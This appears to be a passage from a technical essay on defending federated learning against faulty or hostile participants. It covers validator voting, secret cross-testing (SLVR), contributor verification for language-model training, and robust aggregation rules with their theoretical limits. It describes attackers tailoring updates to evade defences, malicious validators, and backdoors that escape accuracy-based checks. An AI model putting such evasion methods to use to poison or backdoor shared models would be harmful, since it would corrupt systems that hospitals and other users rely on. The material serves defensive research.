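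False objections come largely from small test sets. Suppose the old and new models are equally accurate but disagree on 10% of scans. If a clinic with 50 scans objects whenever accuracy falls by at least 4 points (two scans), it will object by mistake about a quarter of the time. A hospital with 500 scans and the same 4-point threshold will do so about 0.3% of the time. The clinic could demand stronger evidence, but then it would miss more real harm. With an interval as wide as the one in Boston, it would need to see a very large fall in accuracy to be confident that the model had become worse.

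Faulty labels are a different problem because more data doesn't correct them. A hospital that labels scans by an unusual standard may object to every update that improves the model for everyone else. Under a worst-domain rule, it could then block all of those updates, much as a participant with noisy labels can dominate training in agnostic federated learning.

Some validators may also lie. Under the six-vote rule, four dishonest validators who always object raise the rejection rate for sound updates from 0.6% to 34%, and six can reject everything. Under the worst-domain rule, two dishonest validators from the same domain can reject everything. One who never objects can hide harm to its own domain, since both of the domain's validators must object for an update to be rejected. A rule that protects minorities more therefore also gives dishonest minorities more power, and the server has to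 know which domain each validator really represents.

### Testing each update in secret

Voting on the combined model doesn't reveal which participant caused a problem. Testing each update separately would, but an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training data from an update, so participants may not want others to see theirs. *SLVR*, by Choi, Rachuri and colleagues (2025), tests individual updates on other participants' data without revealing the updates or the data.

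It uses secure multi-party computation, which lets several computers calculate a result together without any of them learning the inputs. Participants split each number into random-looking shares and send them to different computers. To share the number 5 among three computers, for example, a participant could send 9, 3 and 4, whose sum, 16, leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 11. One share alone reveals nothing about the original number, but the computers can still add and multiply the shared numbers. The method is secure if fewer than half of the computers are corrupt.

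With 100 participants, of whom at most 10 are assumed to be malicious, a round of SLVR works as follows.

1. Every participant sends shares of its update and of a random sample of its training data.
2. For each update, the computers pick 21 participants at random as a committee. In general the committee has $2m+1$ members, where $m$ is the assumed number of malicious participants, so honest members are always in the majority.
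3. For each committee member's data, the computers calculate how much more accurate the participant's new model is than the previous joint model.
4. They drop the five highest and five lowest of these 21 scores and average the other eleven.
5. They keep the 90 updates with the best averages, and discard any of these whose size exceeds a multiple of the median size.
6. They add up the remaining updates and reveal only the result, so nobody learns which updates failed.

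The tests used 100 participants, 10 of them malicious, and compared SLVR with four rules that check an update's size or direction. Against simple attacks, such as adding noise or reversing the update, most methods scored within a few points of one another. SLVR was sometimes slightly worse. With added noise on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, it scored 86.8%, while the best other method scored 92.1%. The results changed when attackers knew the rule and designed their updates to get past it. The table gives accuracy after 500 rounds of such attacks.

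| Dataset | SLVR | Best rival | Worst rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97.4% | 96.5% | 45.4% |
| Clothing | 83.0% | 79.8% | 58.3% |
| House numbers | 83.6% | 43.1% | 18.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.3% | 29.1% | 12.2% |

This is good evidence that cross-participant testing can stop attacks that simpler checks miss. Choi and colleagues also made the test demanding by letting malicious validators give the best possible score to every malicious update and the worst to every honest one. No false validation data could help the attackers more. Trimming usually removes these false scores, because a random committee of 21 has more than five malicious members only about 0.5% of the time. With 100 committees, though, that still happens about once every two rounds.

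But the attacks aimed to lower overall accuracy, so we can learn little about backdoors from the results. Each test also split a single dataset among the participants, with different mixes of labels, so the tests don't show whether SLVR protects a rare domain. Its design suggests that it wouldn't, because if only two of 100 participants have data from that domain, 62% of committees include neither. When a committee does include one of them and the update harms the rare domain, that participant's score will probably be among the five lowest, which the computers discard.

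SLVR also drops the ten lowest-scoring updates in every round, even when nobody is attacking. The dropped updates are likely to include some from participants with unusual data, and that data may matter most for a model that non-participants will use.

Choi and colleagues have some evidence that SLVR can adapt to new participants and new data. They started with 100 participants who had handwritten digits, then repeatedly either switched 20 of them to house numbers or added 20 new participants with house numbers. Rules that limit an update's size rejected the updates from participants with house numbers, which were much larger than the rest. SLVR accepted enough of these updates for the model to learn both kinds of digit. However, the researchers had switched off SLVR's own size limit for this test, and they recommend using that limit against attackers, especially early in training. No single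 version has therefore been shown both to resist attackers and to adapt to new data.

### The cost of secret testing

Secret testing takes a lot of computation. Choi and colleagues timed it on one laptop with a simulated network, for 10 or 20 participants who each supplied ten validation examples. With 20 participants and ResNet-18, a common image model, the accuracy check took about 7 minutes on a fast local network and 58 minutes on a slower long-distance one. A variant that compares the model's confidence instead of its accuracy took about half as long.

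Those times may cover only one participant's update. Going from 10 to 20 participants raises the committee size from 3 to 5 and the number of tests per round from 30 to 100, so testing every update should take more than three times as long. The measured times rose by only about two thirds, in line with the committee size. If they do cover only one update, a full round for 20 participants would take over two hours even on the fast network, unless many computers shared the work. A federation of 100 would need 2,100 tests per round. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that scaling to more participants and larger models still takes a lot of resources, but point out that computers could run most of the tests in parallel.

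Participants in SLVR also have to send out part of their data, although only as shares. A hospital whose rules forbid patient data from leaving the building in any form could take part in BaFFLe or MedPerf but not in SLVR.

### Checking contributions from strangers

Some language model projects accept contributions from anyone with suitable hardware, so they must check that contributors did the work. In 2025, Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. Outside contributors' computers ran the current model on mathematics and programming problems, and training then made successful attempts more likely.

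A contributor could save money by using a smaller model, so Prime Intellect checked the answers with TOPLOC. The contributor sends a compact fingerprint of the numbers the model computed while generating each answer. A validator runs the finished answer through the correct model and compares the fingerprints. This is faster than generating the answer again, because the validator can process all the words at once.

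A matching fingerprint is good evidence that the answer came from the right model. It doesn't show whether the answer is correct, which requires a separate check, or whether training on the answer will improve the model at other tasks. An honest contributor can pass every test of this kind while the model gets worse at a subject that none of the problems cover.

Templar pays contributors in cryptocurrency to train a language model over the internet. It uses a system called Gauntlet, which comes closer to testing the model's performance. Contributors train on text that Gauntlet assigns them and upload their updates. Validators then measure how much an update lowers the model's loss on the assigned text and on other, randomly chosen text. If the loss falls more on the assigned text, the contributor probably trained on it rather than copying someone else's update. But the bigger fall may partly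 reflect memorisation.

The fall in loss on the random text is evidence that the update helps with text the contributor didn't train on. But the random text comes from the same broad collection as the training text, so the loss there measures performance on new examples from familiar sources. Averaging the loss can also hide harm to a small part of the text, such as a rare language, as a majority vote can.

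## How well does a joint model withstand faulty or hostile participants?

Testing updates on other participants' data catches many bad ones, but it takes validation data and a lot of computation. A server can also protect the model by changing how it combines the updates, which requires no data.

Every additional participant gives the server another update to compare the others with, but might also fail or cheat. Suppose each participant has an independent 2% chance of being faulty. The chance that at least one is faulty is 6% among three hospitals and 64% among fifty. The larger group is therefore much more fragile if one bad update can ruin the model. But if ruining it takes a majority of bad updates, the risk is about 0.1% with three hospitals and practically zero with fifty. More participants therefore make training safer only if the server uses a rule that benefits from the redundancy.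 They must also fail independently, which isn't the case if one attacker controls many phones or every hospital runs the same faulty software.

### One update can move a plain average anywhere

Suppose five honest hospitals propose changing a parameter by 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 5.0. The fifth hospital has an unusual scanner. A sixth sends −20 because of a software fault. The honest updates average 1.8, but all six average −1.83, so the faulty update moves the parameter in the wrong direction.

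If five honest updates add up to 9, a sixth participant can make the average $U$ by sending $6U - 9$. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that one participant can control any weighted sum with fixed, non-zero weights in the same way. If the bad participant has weight $\lambda$ and the others' weighted updates add up to $H$, it gets $U$ by sending $(U - H)/\lambda$. When each participant has a small weight, as in a federation of thousands of phones, the bad one just has to send a larger number. The proof assumes that the bad participant knows the other updates, but a faulty one can do a lot of damage without knowing them. The server can limit the damage, but not eliminate it, by capping the size of updates.

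### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops a share $\beta$ of the highest values and the same share of the lowest, then averages the rest. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, adds up the squared distances from each participant's update to its $K - f - 2$ nearest neighbours, where $K$ is the number of participants and up to $f$ of them may be bad. It then picks the single update with the lowest total.

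When Krum is set to tolerate one bad participant out of six, it scores each update by summing the squared distances to its three nearest neighbours, then picks the update with the lowest score. An update of 1.0 scores 0 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, while 5.0 scores 47.2 and −20 scores about 1,319, so Krum returns 1.0. The median is also 1.0, as is the trimmed mean after dropping the highest and lowest values.

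If fewer than half of the participants are bad, the median of each parameter lies between the lowest and highest honest values. The trimmed mean has the same guarantee if $\beta$ is at least the share of bad participants, so the server has to estimate that share in advance.

Krum requires $2f + 2 < K$, which allows one bad participant out of 6 or 23 out of 50. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) adapts it to tolerate any number below half. Blanchard and colleagues prove that the update Krum chooses points, on average, in roughly the right direction, provided that the honest updates are independent draws from one distribution and not too noisy. With 25 participants, five of them bad, the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient must be less than about an eleventh of the gradient's length. Gradients shrink as training approaches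 an optimum, so this condition becomes harder to meet unless participants use larger batches.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how much accuracy the median and trimmed mean lose when everyone's data come from the same distribution. If a share $\alpha$ of participants is bad and each has $n$ examples, the error of the trimmed mean is of the order of

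$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nK}}$$

apart from logarithms and the effect of the number of parameters. The median's error has an extra term of $1/n$. With 50 participants, 100 examples each and 10% of participants bad, the two terms are 0.010 and 0.014. With 10,000 examples each, both are ten times smaller. So when the data are alike, collecting more of them also reduces the damage that bad participants can do.

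Large models may lose more accuracy. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that under weaker assumptions about the gradients, the error of both rules can be $\sqrt{d}$ times the best achievable for a model with $d$ parameters, or 1,000 times for a model with a million parameters.

### The unusual hospital goes too

In the example, all three rules remove the faulty hospital, but they also remove the unusual one, so their answer of 1.0 is still well below the honest hospitals' mean of 1.8. Agnostic federated learning, which gives more weight to the participants with the highest losses, would probably move the model towards the unusual hospital instead.

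This matters for hospitals outside the group. Suppose the honest numbers are the hospitals' best values for the parameter, and that outside the group, too, one hospital in five has a best value of 5.0 and the rest have 1.0. Lowering the joint value from 1.8 to 1.0 raises the outside hospitals' average squared error from 2.56 to 3.2. The error falls from 0.64 to zero for those with a best value of 1.0, but rises from 10.24 to 16 for those with 5.0.

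Using the median adds less error when no hospital is so extreme. In the earlier worked example with fifty participants, taking the median of their averages instead of the mean would raise the error for a newcomer from 1.22 to about 1.35, if all the variation follows a normal distribution.

Robust aggregation rules can reduce accuracy even when every participant is honest. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) trained digit-recognition models with 20 honest participants whose data differed by class, with some digits much rarer than others. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, while Krum, the median and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all updates) reached only 80% to 90%. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, a model that learned only the two or three most common digits would score in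 that range.

*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) helps to explain this by giving each rule a coefficient $\kappa$ such that the rule's squared error is at most $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest updates. The table shows the coefficients for 20 participants, ignoring constant factors.

| Bad participants allowed for | Lowest possible | Trimmed mean | Krum | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
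| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 1.13 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 9 |

The trimmed mean becomes a plain average when it is configured for zero bad participants. Krum and the median still don't average all the updates in that case, so their error can be as large as the variation between honest participants even if everyone is honest.

### Some error always remains

Even a cleverer rule cannot always remove the fault and keep the unusual hospital. Suppose the server receives five updates of 1.0 and one of 5.0, and we know that at most one is bad. If the 5.0 is bad, the right answer is 1.0. If one of the 1.0s is bad, the honest updates are four 1.0s and a 5.0, and the right answer is their average, 1.8. The server receives the same six numbers in both cases, so any rule must be off by at least 0.4 in one of them. With sixty participants in the same proportions, of whom up to ten may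 be bad, the two possible answers are still 1.0 and 1.8, so adding participants helps only if the share of bad ones falls.

Karimireddy and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem. Let $\delta$ be the share of bad participants, and let $\zeta^2$ be the average squared distance between the honest participants' gradients and their mean. Then for any training method there are cases where the final loss exceeds the honest participants' optimum by at least the order of

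$$\frac{\delta\,\zeta^2}{\mu}$$

where $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves. Longer training doesn't reduce this error, and neither does computing more gradients.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, object that $\zeta^2$ may have no upper limit, because participants' gradients can differ more the further the model is from its optimum. They therefore allow the average squared difference to be as large as $G^2 + B^2\|\nabla L\|^2$, where $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the honest participants' average loss. Under this assumption, no method can guarantee anything unless

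$$\frac{f}{K} < \frac{1}{2 + B^2}$$

and even then the excess loss can be at least $\frac{G^2}{8\mu}$ times $\frac{f}{K - (2+B^2)f}$. The table gives the second factor for 20 participants.

| Bad participants | $B^2 = 0$ | $B^2 = 1$ | $B^2 = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | No guarantee |
| 7 | 1.17 | No guarantee | No guarantee |

A joint model can tolerate up to half of its participants being faulty or hostile only if the honest participants are sufficiently alike. In a diverse federation, the limit may be a third or a quarter.

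However, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the remaining error can vanish if one model can fit every honest participant's data perfectly and the share of bad participants is small enough relative to $B^2$. With a perfect fit, all the honest participants' gradients are zero at the optimum, so $G$ is zero. Such a fit is plausible for a large network when hospitals differ only in their scanners, but impossible if they attach different labels to identical scans. The theorem concerns the loss on the training distribution, so it doesn't guarantee that the model will work at a new hospital.

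### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

Two methods reduce the harm to unusual participants by blending the updates before the server applies a robust rule. One is bucketing, proposed by Karimireddy and colleagues, in which the server randomly sorts the updates into small groups and averages each group. Suppose half of a large federation sends +1 and the other half sends −1. The right answer is 0, but the median is +1 or −1 if one side is even slightly larger. If the server first averages random pairs, about half of the pairs average 0, and the median is almost always 0.

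The drawback is that one bad update spoils its whole group. Groups of two halve the variance between honest updates but can double the share of bad ones, for example from 10% to 20%.

The next table shows accuracy at recognising handwritten digits, first without bucketing and then with buckets of two. In the second experiment, five of the 25 participants copied an honest participant's updates, which gave that participant's data too much weight. Centred clipping, the last rule in the table, shortens any update that is too far from an estimate of the average, which limits the influence of unusual participants without discarding their updates.

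| Rule | No bad participants | Five of 25 copy another |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% / 98.7% | 92.7% / 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% / 93.3% | 37.3% / 53.2% |
| Median | 80.4% / 95.6% | 64.3% / 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% / 97.3% | 78.9% / 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% / 98.8% | 91.5% / 92.6% |

Bucketing helped every rule that had done badly. The plain average still did best against copying, because every copied update was genuine and the average also included everyone else's updates. Defending against extreme updates can therefore worsen the effect of copying.

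Nearest-neighbour mixing, from *Fixing by Mixing*, replaces each update with the average of the $K - f$ updates nearest to it, including itself. In the example, $K - f$ is five. The five updates nearest to each honest hospital's update are the honest ones, so each honest update becomes their mean, 1.8. The faulty update becomes −3.2. The median, trimmed mean and Krum then all return 1.8.

The example favours mixing because the faulty hospital's update is further from the ordinary ones than the unusual hospital's is. If the faulty hospital had sent −2 instead of −20, the four ordinary updates would have been closer to that value than to the unusual hospital's 5.0. Their mixed updates and the final answer would then both be 0.4, which is worse than the 1.0 from a plain median. Mixing limits the worst-case error, but it can't reliably distinguish an honest outlier from a faulty one.

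Allouah and colleagues tested mixing on handwritten digits with 17 participants, four of them bad, and very unevenly distributed labels. They ran five kinds of attack against each rule, and the table gives accuracy under whichever did the most damage.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
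| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

Mixing clearly helps, but training without bad participants reached 98.0% accuracy, so the best defence still lost 19 points on an easy task. Each figure is the highest accuracy reached during training, which a federation could find only by testing the model throughout.

When each honest participant had data from only one class, training failed even with mixing once more than a quarter of participants were bad. Allouah and colleagues found this in *Robust Distributed Learning* for all four rules they combined with mixing.

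Mixing takes more computation than bucketing because the server must compare every pair of updates. The server also has to see each update, which rules out cryptography that reveals only their sum.

### Recent experiments

Newer results still depend heavily on the attack. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) reports a test in which the geometric median scored between 90.7% and 96.7% against five kinds of attack but 9.2% against a sixth. The trimmed mean scored at least 75% against five and 33.6% against the other, with a standard deviation of 16 points. Averaging over the six attacks would make both rules look much safer than they are, since an attacker can choose the attack that works. The paper also found that accuracy fell as participants' data differed more.

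*A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) reports similarly mixed results for older defences. Its own method uses momentum, which carries part of the previous rounds' direction into the next one, and beat the second-best method by 0.7 to 13.8 points in four tests on uneven data. Makris, Dousis and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Federated Learning Aggregation Strategies*, also found that the best strategy varies with the dataset and how the data are distributed.

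Most experiments with published details use small image collections split by label among a few dozen participants or fewer. They measure accuracy on the overall distribution, so they provide little evidence of how much a robust rule reduces accuracy for a newcomer from an unusual domain. *ProDiGy* (2025) warns that severe differences between honest participants can look like hostile behaviour and badly hurt the joint model even without an attack. A domain-generalisation benchmark comparing robust rules with plain averaging would show how much this affects newcomers.

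### Does robust aggregation affect generalisation?

Most theory about faulty or hostile participants concerns how well the model fits the honest training data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) instead studies the out-of-sample gap, the difference between the loss on that data and the loss on new data from the same honest participants. It uses stability, which measures how much the model's loss on any example can change when one training example changes. A stable method has a small gap because no single training example affects the loss much.

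Robust rules can be unstable because a tiny change may alter which updates they keep. For example, a rule might average the closest two of three updates. If the updates are −1, 0 and 0.99, it keeps 0 and 0.99 and returns 0.495. Replacing one of the middle participant's 100 examples could change that participant's update to −0.01. The rule would then keep −1 and −0.01 and return −0.505. That one example would move the result by 1, but would move a plain average by only about 0.003.

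Boudou and colleagues compare two kinds of bad participant. One trains correctly on corrupted data that it chose in advance. The other is fully Byzantine, so it can send anything and change its behaviour after seeing the honest updates. For a near-optimal robust rule and convex losses, they prove that when $f$ of the $K$ participants are bad, corrupted data add an instability of the order of $f/(K-f)$. Byzantine participants can add at least the order of $\sqrt{f/(K-2f)}$ once they make up a third of the total. With five bad participants out of 15, these expressions equal 0.5 and 1. With seven, they equal about 0.9 and 2.6.

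Earlier work had found that the two kinds of participant do similar damage to the fit on training data. The new result gives a reason why Byzantine attacks often look worse on test data, but it relies on constructed worst cases. Boudou and colleagues leave open whether the difference is more than a constant factor when less than a third of participants are bad. In a simulation of 15 participants, Byzantine ones did more damage for every number of bad participants from one to seven.

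A federation could therefore gain from making participants prove cryptographically that their updates come from a dataset they committed to at the start. Byzantine participants could still commit to bad data, but they could no longer send arbitrary updates, which are more harmful.

In *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) analyse federated training in which each participant adds random noise to its update before sending it, to protect privacy. When there is little noise, adding more widens the worst-case generalisation gap, because it makes the robust aggregation rule less stable. Beyond a certain level, adding more narrows the gap, because bad participants can no longer tell whether a particular example is in the honest participants' data and so can't react to it.

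Earlier work showed that combining privacy noise with a robust rule adds a training error that neither causes alone, so the model can still get worse overall. A hospital consortium can't count on strong privacy improving generalisation enough to make up for that error.

### Hidden manipulation

These guarantees concern average loss, so they protect only weakly against backdoors. If a manipulated model gives the wrong output on one input in a thousand, its accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points.

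Robust rules can still help when a manipulated update looks very different from the others, but it need not look different. Diversity makes detection harder, because an honest hospital with rare cases also changes the model in ways that no other hospital does. Karimireddy and colleagues limit their claims to overall accuracy and call targeted backdoors a challenging open problem. A high score in the experiments above is therefore no evidence that a model is free of backdoors.

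### Dropouts, wrong labels and corrupted inputs

Most failures are accidents, such as a participant dropping out, and the server then has to decide how to treat the missing update. Blanchard and colleagues count it as zero. If the sixth hospital in the example had sent nothing, this would give a mean of 1.5, while averaging only the updates that arrived would give the correct 1.8. If the unusual hospital had dropped out as well, the mean of the remaining four would be 1.0, the same as under the robust rules, and no rule for combining updates could recover the missing data.

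Dropouts also weaken the defence against attackers, because the limits on the share of bad participants apply to those who reply. Four bad participants out of 17 make up 24% of the group, but 33% if five honest ones lose their connection.

Wrong labels are less extreme than arbitrary updates, but systematic ones can still do a lot of damage. When four of 17 participants in *Fixing by Mixing* trained on systematically altered labels, accuracy was 33.3% with the median and 36.9% with the trimmed mean. With mixing, all four aggregation rules reached 93% to 95%. Random labelling mistakes should do less harm because they partly cancel out.

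A robust rule can't determine whether an unusual participant's labels are wrong. In the wisdom-tooth study, a trimmed mean might well exclude the dentist who marked far fewer overlaps than the others, whatever the reason for the difference. If most participants share a mistake, for instance because they all correct outlines from the same software, a robust rule will favour the mistake.

There is less evidence about corrupted inputs, such as a bug that inverts every image at one site. *Fixing by Mixing* tests attacks that alter labels or updates, not images. A site with inverted images would probably send updates that stand out, in which case the rules should limit its influence. Milder corruption, such as slight blurring, may be indistinguishable from an ordinary difference between scanners. Training on blurred scans could even help if newcomers have them too.

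### Adversarial inputs

Someone can also attack a finished model by making small changes to an input so that the model gets it wrong. Robust aggregation doesn't address this, since the attack can work even if every participant was honest during training.

A simple model shows what would have to improve. If it scores an image by multiplying each pixel $x_j$ by a weight $w_j$ and adding up the results, an attacker who can change every pixel by up to $\epsilon$ can lower the score by

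$$\epsilon \sum_j |w_j|$$

More participants help only if the resulting weights make this shift smaller relative to the score. Varied data might have this effect by discouraging the model from relying on faint patterns specific to one scanner, but FedAvg, the median and Krum are not designed to produce it.

Participants could also train on images altered to raise the loss as much as possible. This takes extra computation at every step, which may be more than phones and small clinics can handle. Each participant would also be defending its own local model, and the average of several defended models may not be well defended, especially when the participants' data differ.

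Joint training may even make such attacks easier. Every participant receives the joint model's parameters and can use them to work out which changes to an image would fool it, while a company that keeps its model on its own server reveals only the outputs. The experiments on robust rules described here tested finished models on ordinary images, so they provide no evidence on whether joint training has this effect. A useful test would train local-only, pooled and federated models in the same way on altered images, then compare them on altered images from a hospital that took no part.
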